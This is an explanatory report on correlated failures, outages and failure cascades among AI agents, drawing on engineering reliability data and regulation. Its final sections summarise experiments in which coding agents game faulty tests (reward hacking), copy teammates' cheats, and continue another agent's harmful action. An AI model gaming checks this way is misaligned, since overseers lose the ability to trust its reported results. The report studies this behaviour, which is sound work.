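Agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct, but it isn't proof, even when it is unanimous. Kohli's panel was right on 91 per cent of unanimous items and only 63 per cent of the rest, so sending disagreements to a person would be a sensible use of staff time. Gradient Institute recommends checks that work by a different method, such as human review or fixed rules. For example, a rule that puts on hold any insulin order below half the usual amount doesn't depend on a language model reading a web page correctly.

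### Borrowing the common-cause factor

Engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. A power station may have two pumps so that it can keep running if one fails, but a flood or a bad batch of parts can stop both. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on reliability, explains that engineers usually split each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause events that take out the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share of the failure rate that comes from common causes. The beta-factor method is the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and β is typically 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment.

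Suppose two components each fail 5 per cent of the time, and β, the share of those failures that come from a common cause, is 10 per cent. A common cause then makes both fail 0.5 per cent of the time. Each also fails independently about 4.5 per cent of the time, so their independent failures coincide about 0.2 per cent of the time. Both therefore fail together about 0.7 per cent of the time, nearly three times the 0.25 per cent expected if all failures were independent.

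For two components with the same failure rate p, the beta factor and the correlation are closely related:

ρ = β(1 − p) / (1 − βp)

When failures are rare, the correlation and β are almost equal. Kohli's models were wrong on about 32 per cent of items, and at that error rate a correlation of 0.39 implies a β of about 0.49. So about half of the models' errors would count as common-cause failures, compared with at most a tenth of failures in well-designed equipment. The comparison is rough, because a hard question is a different kind of common cause from a flood.

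The factor also fits large groups of models poorly. With a β of 0.49, the formula predicts that all nine of Kohli's models would be wrong on about 158 items, but they were all wrong on 51. It also predicts that at least five of the nine would be wrong on about 17 per cent of items, but the panel's vote was wrong on 28 per cent. The method assumes that a common cause makes every model fail, whereas a misleading sentence might fool six of the nine. It seems better suited to an agent with a single backup, or to a cloud outage that stops every customer.

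*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the factor to AI agents. Three models from different developers listed the hazard warnings from official web pages about chemicals, and a majority vote combined their lists. A single model made a mistake in 37 cases, and the vote corrected 36 of them. No two models failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if failures were independent.

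This is the most encouraging result for redundancy, but it is weak evidence. The study made 270 model calls on only nine chemicals. Each model's mistakes clustered on a few of them, and the chance of seeing no overlap was 4 in 7 if the models were independent. The study also had to assume values for the common-cause factor, which it suggests estimating from how the models disagree on new tasks.

Their set-up shows two further ways to lose the benefit of using several agents. If the step that combines the answers fails on 5 per cent of tasks, most of the gain from voting is lost. If an earlier agent gives all three models the wrong page, voting cannot correct the error.

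### From test questions to agents that act

Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, a hospital's agent searches, calls other software and places orders, and it can notice an error message and try again. Agents' mistakes could be less correlated than models' test answers because different firms give their agents different instructions and data, or more correlated if many agents read the same supplier's website.

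*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the new experiment, agents from five coding systems wrote 48 programs that passed an initial test, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs.

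At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, which gives a joint-failure ratio of 3.7. Calculated separately for each of the three programming languages, the ratio ranged from about 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal, although each language had 419 joint failures.

The difference comes from the expected number, which depends heavily on the worst programs. One program failed 10,469 times, far more than any other. Based on the published counts, it seems to account for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, the ratio for all languages together would be about 14. One very bad agent in a sample can therefore make the others look more independent than they are.

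Many of the shared mistakes came from one part of the specification, which asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents used a formula for the wrong circle. Majority voting still reduced failures, with single programs failing 387 times on average and groups of three that voted failing 131 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The share was 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

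Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found that stronger models' failures overlapped less. The two studies may not conflict, because Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answers models choose, while the other study looked at whether programs fail the same tests, after removing programs that failed basic checks. The difference still matters because it affects whether correlated failure will grow as models improve.

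Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared 19 coding agents on 500 real software bugs. An agent consists of a model and a framework, which supplies its tools and instructions. Two agents that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in different frameworks had the same outcome on 93 per cent of tasks. Two good agents will often both succeed, so this agreement is hard to interpret without their failure rates, which were 21 and 22 per cent. Together, these figures imply that both agents failed on about 18 per cent of tasks, about four times the 4.5 per cent expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.8.

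The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.47 for two agents that ran the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the framework seems to matter less as models improve, and if two firms build quite different agents on one model, those agents may fail on much the same tasks.

Of the 500 bugs, there were 55 that no agent solved. Twelve of these needed only a small change to one file, and human experts had judged that each would take less than an hour to fix. In ten of the twelve, the best agents repaired a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how much to change.

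Watching how agents work may not reveal whether they will fail together, because two agents can make the same mistake through different steps. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports on 143,209 runs, in which agents with nearly equal success rates worked in consistently different ways.

Having models write in different logical languages can slightly reduce how often they make the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise logical statements. On one benchmark, two wrong translations had the same meaning in 25 per cent of cases when they were in the same logical language and in 22 per cent when they were in different ones. On another benchmark, the figures were 10 and 6 per cent.

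Researchers chose the tasks in all of these experiments, so the results show that models can fail together but not how often customers' agents do. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found a link between ChatGPT outages and trading in field data, but it concerns dependence on a service, not shared mistakes. Hospitals, shops and software companies hold more useful records, because they know which orders turned out to be wrong. A supervisor could ask several of them to run the same test orders through their agents, without sending the orders to the wholesaler, and then count the mistakes the agents share.

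### Setting a limit on the ratio

As with suppliers' shares, a threshold for the joint-failure ratio could be derived from a tolerance. Suppose the supervisor will tolerate at most one unnoticed wrong order in 1,000. Each of the hospital's two agents gets 2 per cent of orders wrong, and staff see only the orders on which the agents disagree. Suppose also, to be cautious, that the agents always make the same mistake when both are wrong.

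If the agents' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.04 per cent of orders. The limit is 0.1 per cent, so the largest acceptable ratio of the actual rate to the independent rate is 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.03. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both agents would be wrong on 0.8 per cent of orders, eight times the limit.

Testing this would take many orders. In 10,000 test orders, the supervisor would expect 4 joint mistakes from independent agents and 10 from agents exactly at the limit, so chance could easily determine whether agents near the limit pass. A correlation of 0.39 would produce about 80 joint mistakes, which would be easy to detect.

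If the agents failed the test, replacing one with another company's model might not be enough, given how much the errors of different developers' models still correlate. A separate rule that caught nine in ten of the remaining wrong orders would reduce them to 0.08 per cent, which is within the limit.

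## Outage duration: interruptions of AI and cloud services

An agent that stops working is easier to notice than one that orders the wrong medicine. Providers publish when their outages begin and end, but an outage can still have several defensible lengths, as the Claude errors of 23 November did. Outages of the same length can also do very different amounts of harm.

### Four ways to measure an interruption

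Availability is the share of time that a service works. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours of downtime a year, which may be one long outage or 105 outages of five minutes. In the ordering example, the hospital can wait only eight hours to place an order during the flu epidemic, so the long outage could leave patients without medicine. The five-minute outages would have little effect, because the hospital's agent could try again a few minutes later.

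Two other measures tell these cases apart. The time between failures is how long a service runs, on average, before it fails, and the time to recovery is how long it then takes to return. Together they determine availability:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to recovery)

A service can be available 99.9 per cent of the year with very different outages. If it has 105 short outages, the time between failures is about 83 hours and the time to recovery is five minutes. If it has one long outage, the time between failures is about 8,751 hours and the time to recovery is 8.8 hours.

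User-hours lost is the sum of the hours each user goes without the service. If provider A fails for eight hours, its 400 customer organisations lose 400 × 8 = 3,200 organisation-hours. If half of them switch to another provider within an hour, the loss is 200 × 1 + 200 × 8 = 1,800. If the other providers have room for only 120 customers, as calculated earlier, the loss is 120 × 1 + 280 × 8 = 2,360.

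A total like this doesn't show how the loss is spread. The total would also be 3,200 organisation-hours if all 1,000 organisations lost their agents for 3 hours 12 minutes, but most could then still place their orders the same day. A supervisor whose tolerance is stated in hours therefore also needs to know the longest interruption at any hospital.

### When an outage ends

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a major failure in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025 that lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the start as 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and the end as 2:20 p.m. the next day.

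The cause was a flaw in the software that keeps the internet address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Two copies of a program were updating the records at the same time. One was running late and replaced the new records with old ones, and the other then deleted the old records as out of date. This left the database without an address, so nothing could make a new connection to it.

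Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many that the attempts timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers worked out a fix during the outage.

The length of the outage depended on what a customer was using:

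| AWS service | What went wrong for customers | Time until full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Could not connect to the database | 2 h 52 min |
| Connect (call centres) | Calls failed or went silent | 13 h 24 min |
| EC2 (rented servers) | Could not reliably start new servers | 14 h 2 min |
| Redshift (data analysis) | Could not query some of their data | 28 h 18 min |

Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so some customers may have noticed very little. Others could use copies of their databases in another region, although the copies fell out of date. AWS did not publish how many customers were affected. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

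The gap between fixing the cause and recovering was far wider in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC on 19 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A bug in the company's checking software had let bad data through, and computers that received the data crashed. More than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

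CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not restore computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage began. If the average affected machine took one day to recover, the loss was about 190 million machine-hours, compared with about 10 million if every machine had recovered when CrowdStrike withdrew the update.

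### Two AI outages in 2026

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's API had errors for 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced the problem to an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system extended a routine job to the wrong network devices and removed the routes for traffic into and out of one region.

OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, and service recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time. The provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then switched on in other regions and blocked legitimate requests, causing errors again until 2:26 p.m. OpenAI did not publish the number of users affected. It opened its public notice 52 minutes after the errors began, based on the notice time reported by the news site BTW Media, so a hospital relying on the notice would have had that much less time to phone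 the wholesaler.

The overlapping outages of 3 September were shorter but probably more serious for stability, because they hit firms' usual backups along with their main suppliers. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations, and the start times for Claude and Grok come from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026):

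| Service | Start (Pacific time) | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., then more errors later | A routing error |

SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to "compute partners" who had also lost service, but did not name them. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

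The overlap lasted somewhere between 34 and 93 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, gives the higher figure, which is exactly the time from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. It therefore seems to treat ChatGPT as down throughout, but OpenAI's first period of errors lasted only 34 minutes.

Organisations that depended on these services had their own recovery times. Duke University's IT office logged the failures as its own service issue. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) marked the OpenAI problem resolved at 2:33 p.m. Eastern time, almost an hour and a half after the last of the three companies had restored service. Ticong noted that applications built on one company's interface can't switch to a backup automatically unless someone has set this up beforehand. That person would also have to check that staff can finish the same task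 on the backup without new permissions or rewritten prompts.

### How long AI outages usually last

OpenAI has published accounts of several other outages in 2026, which together with the July one give a rough idea of the spread:

| OpenAI's account of | Length | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 30 min | A scheduling system reduced the capacity available to models |
| 2 June | 2 h 15 min | Not a single region or product; several services slowed or failed |
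| 14 July | 40 min | A change in routing overloaded part of the system |
| 19 July | 57 min | Cloud maintenance in one region |
| 23 July | 6 h 42 min | A network provider's maintenance error |
| 25 July | 1 h 25 min, in two parts | An incompatible configuration update |

The median outage lasted about 1 hour 10 minutes, but the average was just over two hours because the outage of 23 July accounts for more than half of the total duration. The average would be a poor guide to how long a hospital has to cope without the service. The four July outages lasted 9 hours and 44 minutes in total. If every period of elevated errors counts as downtime, OpenAI exceeded in 11 days the downtime that a 99.9 per cent availability target allows in a year. However, many users noticed nothing during some of those hours, and OpenAI probably writes detailed accounts only of its more serious failures.

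The fullest recent data come from *AIDA* (2026), a registry of outages at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 1,529 incidents for Anthropic, of which 303 exposed developers to disruption. The first two columns below are from the registry, and the other three follow from them and the 16,056 hours in the period:

| Provider | Disruptions for developers | Total hours | Average length | Average time between them | Time without disruption |
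|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2 h 46 min | 50 h | 94.8% |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5 h 4 min | 87 h | 94.5% |
| xAI (Grok) | 61 | 234 | 3 h 51 min | 259 h | 98.5% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 35 | 5 h 47 min | 2,670 h | 99.8% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly the same share of disrupted time, but Anthropic's disruptions were more frequent and shorter. Anthropic's pattern would be better for a hospital that can wait a few hours, and OpenAI's for an agent that has to run for a long time without interruption. If disruptions come at random and each one stops the agent, a 12-hour job has about a 21 per cent chance of being interrupted on Anthropic's figures and 13 per cent on OpenAI's. These are upper estimates, because many disruptions affect only some models or some users.

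*EdgeBench* (2026), a test in which agents work for 12 hours or more, found that GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours.

The registry is less reliable for comparing providers. Companies decide what to put on their status pages, so one that discloses more problems can look worse than one that discloses fewer. *AIDA* records 67 incidents for the AI services of Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds but no hours of exposure, which may reflect what those companies publish as much as how well their services ran.

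The overlap on 3 September could have been a coincidence. If outages at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were independent, all three would be disrupted at once for 0.052 × 0.055 × 0.015 of the time, or about 40 minutes in 22 months. One overlap of an hour or so would therefore not be very surprising. However, the registry includes minor disruptions, and three serious ones at the same time would be much rarer. Outages may also cluster in busy hours, which would make overlaps more common even without shared equipment.

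A poor rule for when an outage ends can distort any of these figures. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 24 November 2026* (2026) lists a 164-hour, 37-minute incident in which the Claude add-in disappeared from Microsoft Office for people with personal accounts. Anthropic stated that Claude's core functions were working normally. Counting this incident as downtime would lower Claude's calculated availability for the year by almost two percentage points.

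The recorded length of an outage can overstate the disruption. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status record, lists a Claude outage on 26 and 27 March 2026 as lasting 9 hours and 46 minutes, but the error rate had returned to normal about three hours before Anthropic closed the incident. The record attributes the failure to slower network connections between parts of Anthropic's own system.

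### What trading during outages shows about dependence

An outage takes a service away from all its users at once, so its effects can show how much they rely on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that during ChatGPT outages, stock trading fell more for companies that had just released news. This is consistent with some investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news and trading less without it.

The method is persuasive because outages are not timed to company announcements. ChatGPT may fail more often when demand is heavy, which may also be when markets are busy. This possible bias would raise trading during outages, so the real effect of losing ChatGPT would be larger than the measured one.

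*AIDA* reports a similar test on Base, a blockchain network, and controls for the date and hour of day to avoid mistaking normal variation in activity for the effect of an outage. It also examines activity two days after an eight-hour disruption. This matters because an outage may delay trades rather than prevent them.

Tests like these can show that people depend on a service, but not that losing it does harm. Investors might lose nothing by trading less for an hour. The result also depends on how easily people can switch. If most investors now have accounts with two AI companies, trading might hardly change when ChatGPT fails, even though they rely on AI more than they did in 2024. Outages that hit several companies at once, like those of 3 September, would be better for measuring dependence on AI as a whole.

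A supervisor could run the same test on medicine orders. If the wholesaler normally gets 1,000 orders a day and gets 850 on a day when provider A is down, about 150 of A's 400 customers apparently found no other way to order, and the supervisor could ask them why. The test would give better evidence of substitutability than customers' guesses about how quickly they could switch.

### What duration leaves out

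Outage duration does not capture problems that occur while a service is up. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined companies that host open-weight models for others to use. Some reported success when a request had failed, or sent back an empty reply. An agent that checks only the success code might treat an empty reply as a finished task. The share of slow responses also varied, from under 0.3 per cent at some companies to nearly 5 per cent at others.

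A provider can also withdraw a model permanently. *When the Model Retires* (2026) explains that every request to the model fails from the shutdown date, whereas a program can keep using an old software library. The paper cites reports that the usual life of a model has shortened from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired all of its Claude 3 models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

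Status pages would not list the scheduled retirement of a model as an outage, but a hospital whose software company missed the deadline to switch would lose its ordering agent until someone moved it to a new model and tested it. The notice period makes a retirement easier to prepare for than a network failure, but waiting does not restore service because the old model never comes back. A supervisor could ask firms how long their last change of model took and compare the answer with the notice their provider gives.

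Recovery also takes longer for an agent than for a chatbot. When a chatbot returns, its user can repeat the question. An agent may have stopped halfway through a job, for example after sending an order but before recording it, and may send the order again when it restarts. Suppose provider A is down for seven and a half hours and hospital staff then need an hour to check what the agent had done. The outage recorded in A's log would be within the eight hours that the hospital could wait in an epidemic, but the next order would go out after eight and a half hours.

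The AWS outage also had lingering effects. Lambda, the AWS service for running small programs on demand, had enough capacity again by 11:27 a.m. but did not clear its backlog until 2:15 p.m. After the September outage, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from their phones might have to reconnect the phones.

### When the law requires a report

Financial firms in the EU already have numerical rules for reporting outages. Under DORA, the same law that requires them to keep registers of their suppliers, a firm must tell its supervisor about every major incident. The European Commission set the thresholds in a 2024 regulation:

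| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Length of the incident | More than 24 hours |
| Downtime of technology that supports a critical function | More than 2 hours |
| Clients affected | More than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Other financial firms affected | More than 30% of those involved in the service |
| Transactions affected | More than 10% of the daily average, by number or value |
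| Geographical spread | Two or more EU countries |
| Costs and losses | More than €100,000 |

An incident is usually major if it affects critical services and passes the threshold for at least two criteria. The two rows on time count as one criterion, and so do the three on clients, other firms and transactions. Damage to reputation and loss of data are also criteria. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss is enough without a second criterion.

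Suppose a bank in two EU countries uses an agent built on Claude to run a critical payment service. If the agent had stopped for as long as Claude had errors on 3 September, 2 hours and 50 minutes, the bank would have passed the thresholds for downtime and geography and would have had to report the incident. If it had used ChatGPT and lost access for 34 minutes, it would still have had to report if more than 10 per cent of its clients had lost the service, because it would have passed the thresholds for clients and geography. Downtime is measured on the bank's own service, so a bank with a working backup might have nothing to report.

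The regulation also treats repeated incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months, and together meet the criteria. Several five-minute outages at a bank can therefore count as a major incident.

AI laws define incidents by the harm they cause and have no comparable thresholds for downtime. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition would exclude most outages, because a disruption that ends after three hours is not irreversible. Reports are usually due within 15 days, or within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

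California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include the theft of a model's parameters that leads to injury, and loss of control over a model, but not ordinary outages.

Some public records treat outages as AI incidents. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international monitor, classes the September failures as a direct harm to users' access, though the entry does not represent the OECD's official view. Companies also voluntarily publish accounts of their outages. AWS promises one when a failure affects a "significant percentage" of a service, but does not specify the percentage.

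A rule for AI providers could take the same form as the financial rule, with thresholds for hours of downtime, the share of customers affected and how many of those customers provide vital services. It would mainly create a record of outages, because the financial rule gives a firm four hours to notify its supervisor after classifying an incident as major, and up to 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A hospital that can go only eight hours without a service during an epidemic would need its provider to notify it much sooner.

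## Cascade size: blackouts in power grids and the spread of failures among agents

Prompt notice matters even more if one failure can cause others. If a supplier's agent publishes the wrong pack size for a medicine, pharmacies' agents may order ten times as much as they need, and an agent that uses those orders to forecast demand may then overestimate it. To judge how far such a cascade might go, a supervisor would want to know its branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. The length of an outage and the overlap between two models' mistakes don't measure this spread.

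Engineers have estimated branching ratios for power lines for well over a decade. Their records are far better than any for AI agents, so power grids are a good place to see how useful the measure is.

### How engineers count generations

When a transmission line disconnects, its load shifts to other lines, which may overload and disconnect too. Utilities log the minute at which each line goes out, but the log doesn't show which outage caused which. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, therefore grouped ten years of outages at a North American utility by timing alone, using two rules:

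- A gap of more than an hour starts a new cascade, because operators usually finish their response within an hour.
- Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, because the grid's automatic reactions take less than a minute.

For example, outages at 2:00, 2:00, 2:07 and 2:30 form one cascade with three generations of two, one and one outages. Most cascades have only one generation. Researchers have to keep these in the data, because dropping them would exaggerate how far outages spread.

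The utility's 8,864 outages formed 5,227 cascades. This table adds up the first six generations across all of them:

| Generation | Outages | Outages per outage in the generation before |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6,254 | |
| Second | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| Third | 434 | 0.38 |
| Fourth | 227 | 0.52 |
| Fifth | 155 | 0.68 |
| Sixth | 95 | 0.61 |

Of the 8,864 outages, 2,610 came after the first generation of their cascade, so the average branching ratio is 2,610 / 8,864 = 0.29. The denominator includes every outage, even those that caused no others. Doubling the two time gaps barely changed the estimates.

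The average of 0.29 mostly reflects the first steps, where most of the outages occur. The value rises from 0.18 in the first step to about 0.75 in the later ones, probably in part because each lost line weakens the grid. Another reason may be that cascades lasting five generations tend to happen in storms or at times of heavy demand, when every line is more likely to fail.

### From the ratio to an expected total

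Suppose F first failures each directly cause b further failures on average. The second generation then has Fb failures, the third Fb², and so on, and the expected total T is:

T = F + Fb + Fb² + Fb³ + …

Multiplying both sides by b gives the same series without its first term, so bT = T − F. Rearranging gives:

T = F / (1 − b)

The formula gives 6,254 / (1 − 0.294), or about 8,860 outages, for the utility's data. Its match with the recorded total doesn't test the formula, because the ratio was calculated from the same totals. The formula gives a forecast only when someone applies it to new first failures and assumes the ratio will stay the same.

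In the ordering example, suppose 10 agents start by placing a wrong order and other organisations' agents rely on what they did:

| Branching ratio | Expected total from 10 first failures |
|---|---|
| 0.29 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

These totals don't account for agents that have already failed. An agent that already has the wrong pack size can't pick it up again, so a real cascade slows as fewer unaffected agents remain. The total in the last row would include every organisation in the example, which is clearly too many.

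### Why the average misleads near one

Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about two expected failures, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 100. A measurement error of 0.05 could therefore double the forecast for a fragile system, though it would hardly matter for a well-contained one.

Cascades with the same ratio also vary widely in size. Engineers often assume that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events. Under this assumption, at a ratio of 0.9, a cascade that starts with one failure goes no further 41 per cent of the time, and more than half of all cascades have only one or two failures. The average is 10 because the fewer than 2 per cent of cascades that reach 100 failures contain about a third of all failures. A supervisor who watches 20 cascades has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing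 none that large.

A limit on the ratio should allow for variation in the total number of failures. Suppose every organisation with a failed agent has to phone the wholesaler, whose staff can take 400 orders a day. With 10 first failures, the expected total reaches 400 at a ratio of 0.975, but the standard deviation is then nearly 800, so the wholesaler would often be overwhelmed. To keep the average plus two standard deviations below 400, the ratio must be at most about 0.92. That limit is somewhat cautious, because the calculation ignores repeat failures.

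The formula doesn't work when the ratio is above one, because each generation of failures is on average larger than the last and the series has no finite sum. At a ratio of 1.2, for example, it gives 10 / (1 − 1.2) = −50. A cascade then either dies out early by chance or grows until too few unaffected agents are left to sustain it. At 1.2, a cascade from one first failure has a 69 per cent chance of dying out early, but the chance that ten separate ones all do is only about 2 per cent. If any agent can affect any other, a cascade that takes off reaches about a third of the 1,000 organisations at a ratio of 1.2 and about 80 per cent at a ratio of 2.

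### Large blackouts and the regulators' data

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so very large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Dobson (2019), in *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages*, plotted the demand that blackouts cut off in western North America between 1984 and 2006. A blackout ten times as large was only about ten times as rare. Rare large blackouts therefore cut off about as much demand in total as frequent medium ones. The large ones probably also do more harm per customer, because they tend to last longer and neighbouring areas can't help.

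The number of generations in a cascade also has a heavy tail. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) found, in 14 years of data from one utility, that the share of cascades with k generations falls roughly as 1/k³, so cascades with two generations are about an eighth as common as cascades with one. Dobson proposed the exponent, 3.0 for this utility, as an indicator, since a lower exponent means more long cascades. During storms the exponent fell to 2.2, and the share of cascades with at least ten generations rose from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent.

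American transmission owners must report line outages to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. The branching ratio seems to have remained a research measure with no legal limit. Planning standards instead require the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. Regulators have contributed to measuring cascades mainly by making every owner record outages in the same way, which lets researchers calculate new indicators from old data.

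The estimated ratio also depends on which failures the owners count. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracked lost demand and isolated parts of the network as well as line outages. The ratio was closer to one when all three were combined than when any was used alone. Counting only agents' wrong orders could similarly underestimate the spread of failures if some wrong orders cause other agents to stall and the stalls go unrecorded.

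### Agents that copied a cheat

Experimenters can plant the first failure, so they know where it began. Vaid (2026) did this in most of the 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which used 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent had to write a program and check it against tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway was cheating, which researchers call reward hacking because the agent earns a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

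When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of each member's work, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, against 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

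In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. These agents may have been learning a method as much as taking the label for permission, since a rejected cheat still shows how to get past the test.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled submissions from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among the rest, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of agents without one. On the first of two programming problems, the share of agents cheating grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent.

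### Looking for a branching ratio in the networks

The branching ratio may be lower than the figure of about 2.5 that comes from multiplying six neighbours by the 42-point difference in cheating. An agent with a cheating neighbour may have had several, and this calculation counts the whole effect once for each of them.

Another approach is to use growth over time. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, which is growth of about 40 per cent a round. If no cheater ever stopped, each one added about 0.4 new cheaters per round. That isn't a branching ratio either, because a cheater can go on influencing its neighbours in later rounds, and the experiment ended while cheating was still rising.

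Both estimates also assume that cheating spread from agent to agent, which is only partly true. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11 per cent is about 21 agents. The planted cheater had six neighbours, so at least 15 of the 21 can't have copied it directly. Vaid reports that some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and a follow-up experiment suggests one reason. When agents saw six teammates submit honest code that failed, 14 per cent cheated with no cheat to copy.

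Cheating depended heavily on the problem. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network again contained a planted cheater. The 2 per cent figure for agents without a cheating neighbour seems to include the agents from the second problem, which would make it too low as a baseline for the first.

The published totals are therefore enough to show that cheating spread, but not to calculate a branching ratio. The full data could be enough, because Vaid plans to release each agent's results and the experiment fixed who could see whose work. For each agent that started to cheat, an analyst could divide responsibility among the neighbours that had cheated in the previous round, after subtracting the rate at which agents cheat when they see only honest work.

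Even then, the ratio would describe the experiment rather than agents in general. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratio, in the simplest case, as the number of other agents that receive an affected agent's output before that agent recovers, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the problem. Vaid set the first number by giving every agent six neighbours. With three, the ratio might have been about half as large.

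In tests by Wu and colleagues, agents carried out a harmful action in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent of cases when they took over a half-finished task in which another agent was already moving towards that action. Wu and colleagues warn against estimating a branching ratio from these one-step results, because the tests did not measure how often agents in real use hand work to one another.

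### What makes a ratio rise or fall

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, did estimate a ratio. In their experiments, each agent in a chain saw several programs that had passed the previous agent's tests, then wrote its own. If a small fraction x of those programs cheat and the agent sees k of them, its chance of seeing a cheat is about kx. If it copies the cheat with probability θ and otherwise passes honestly with probability u, the fraction of cheats among its own passing programs is about kxθ / u. The fraction therefore changes at each step by a factor of:

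R = kθ / u

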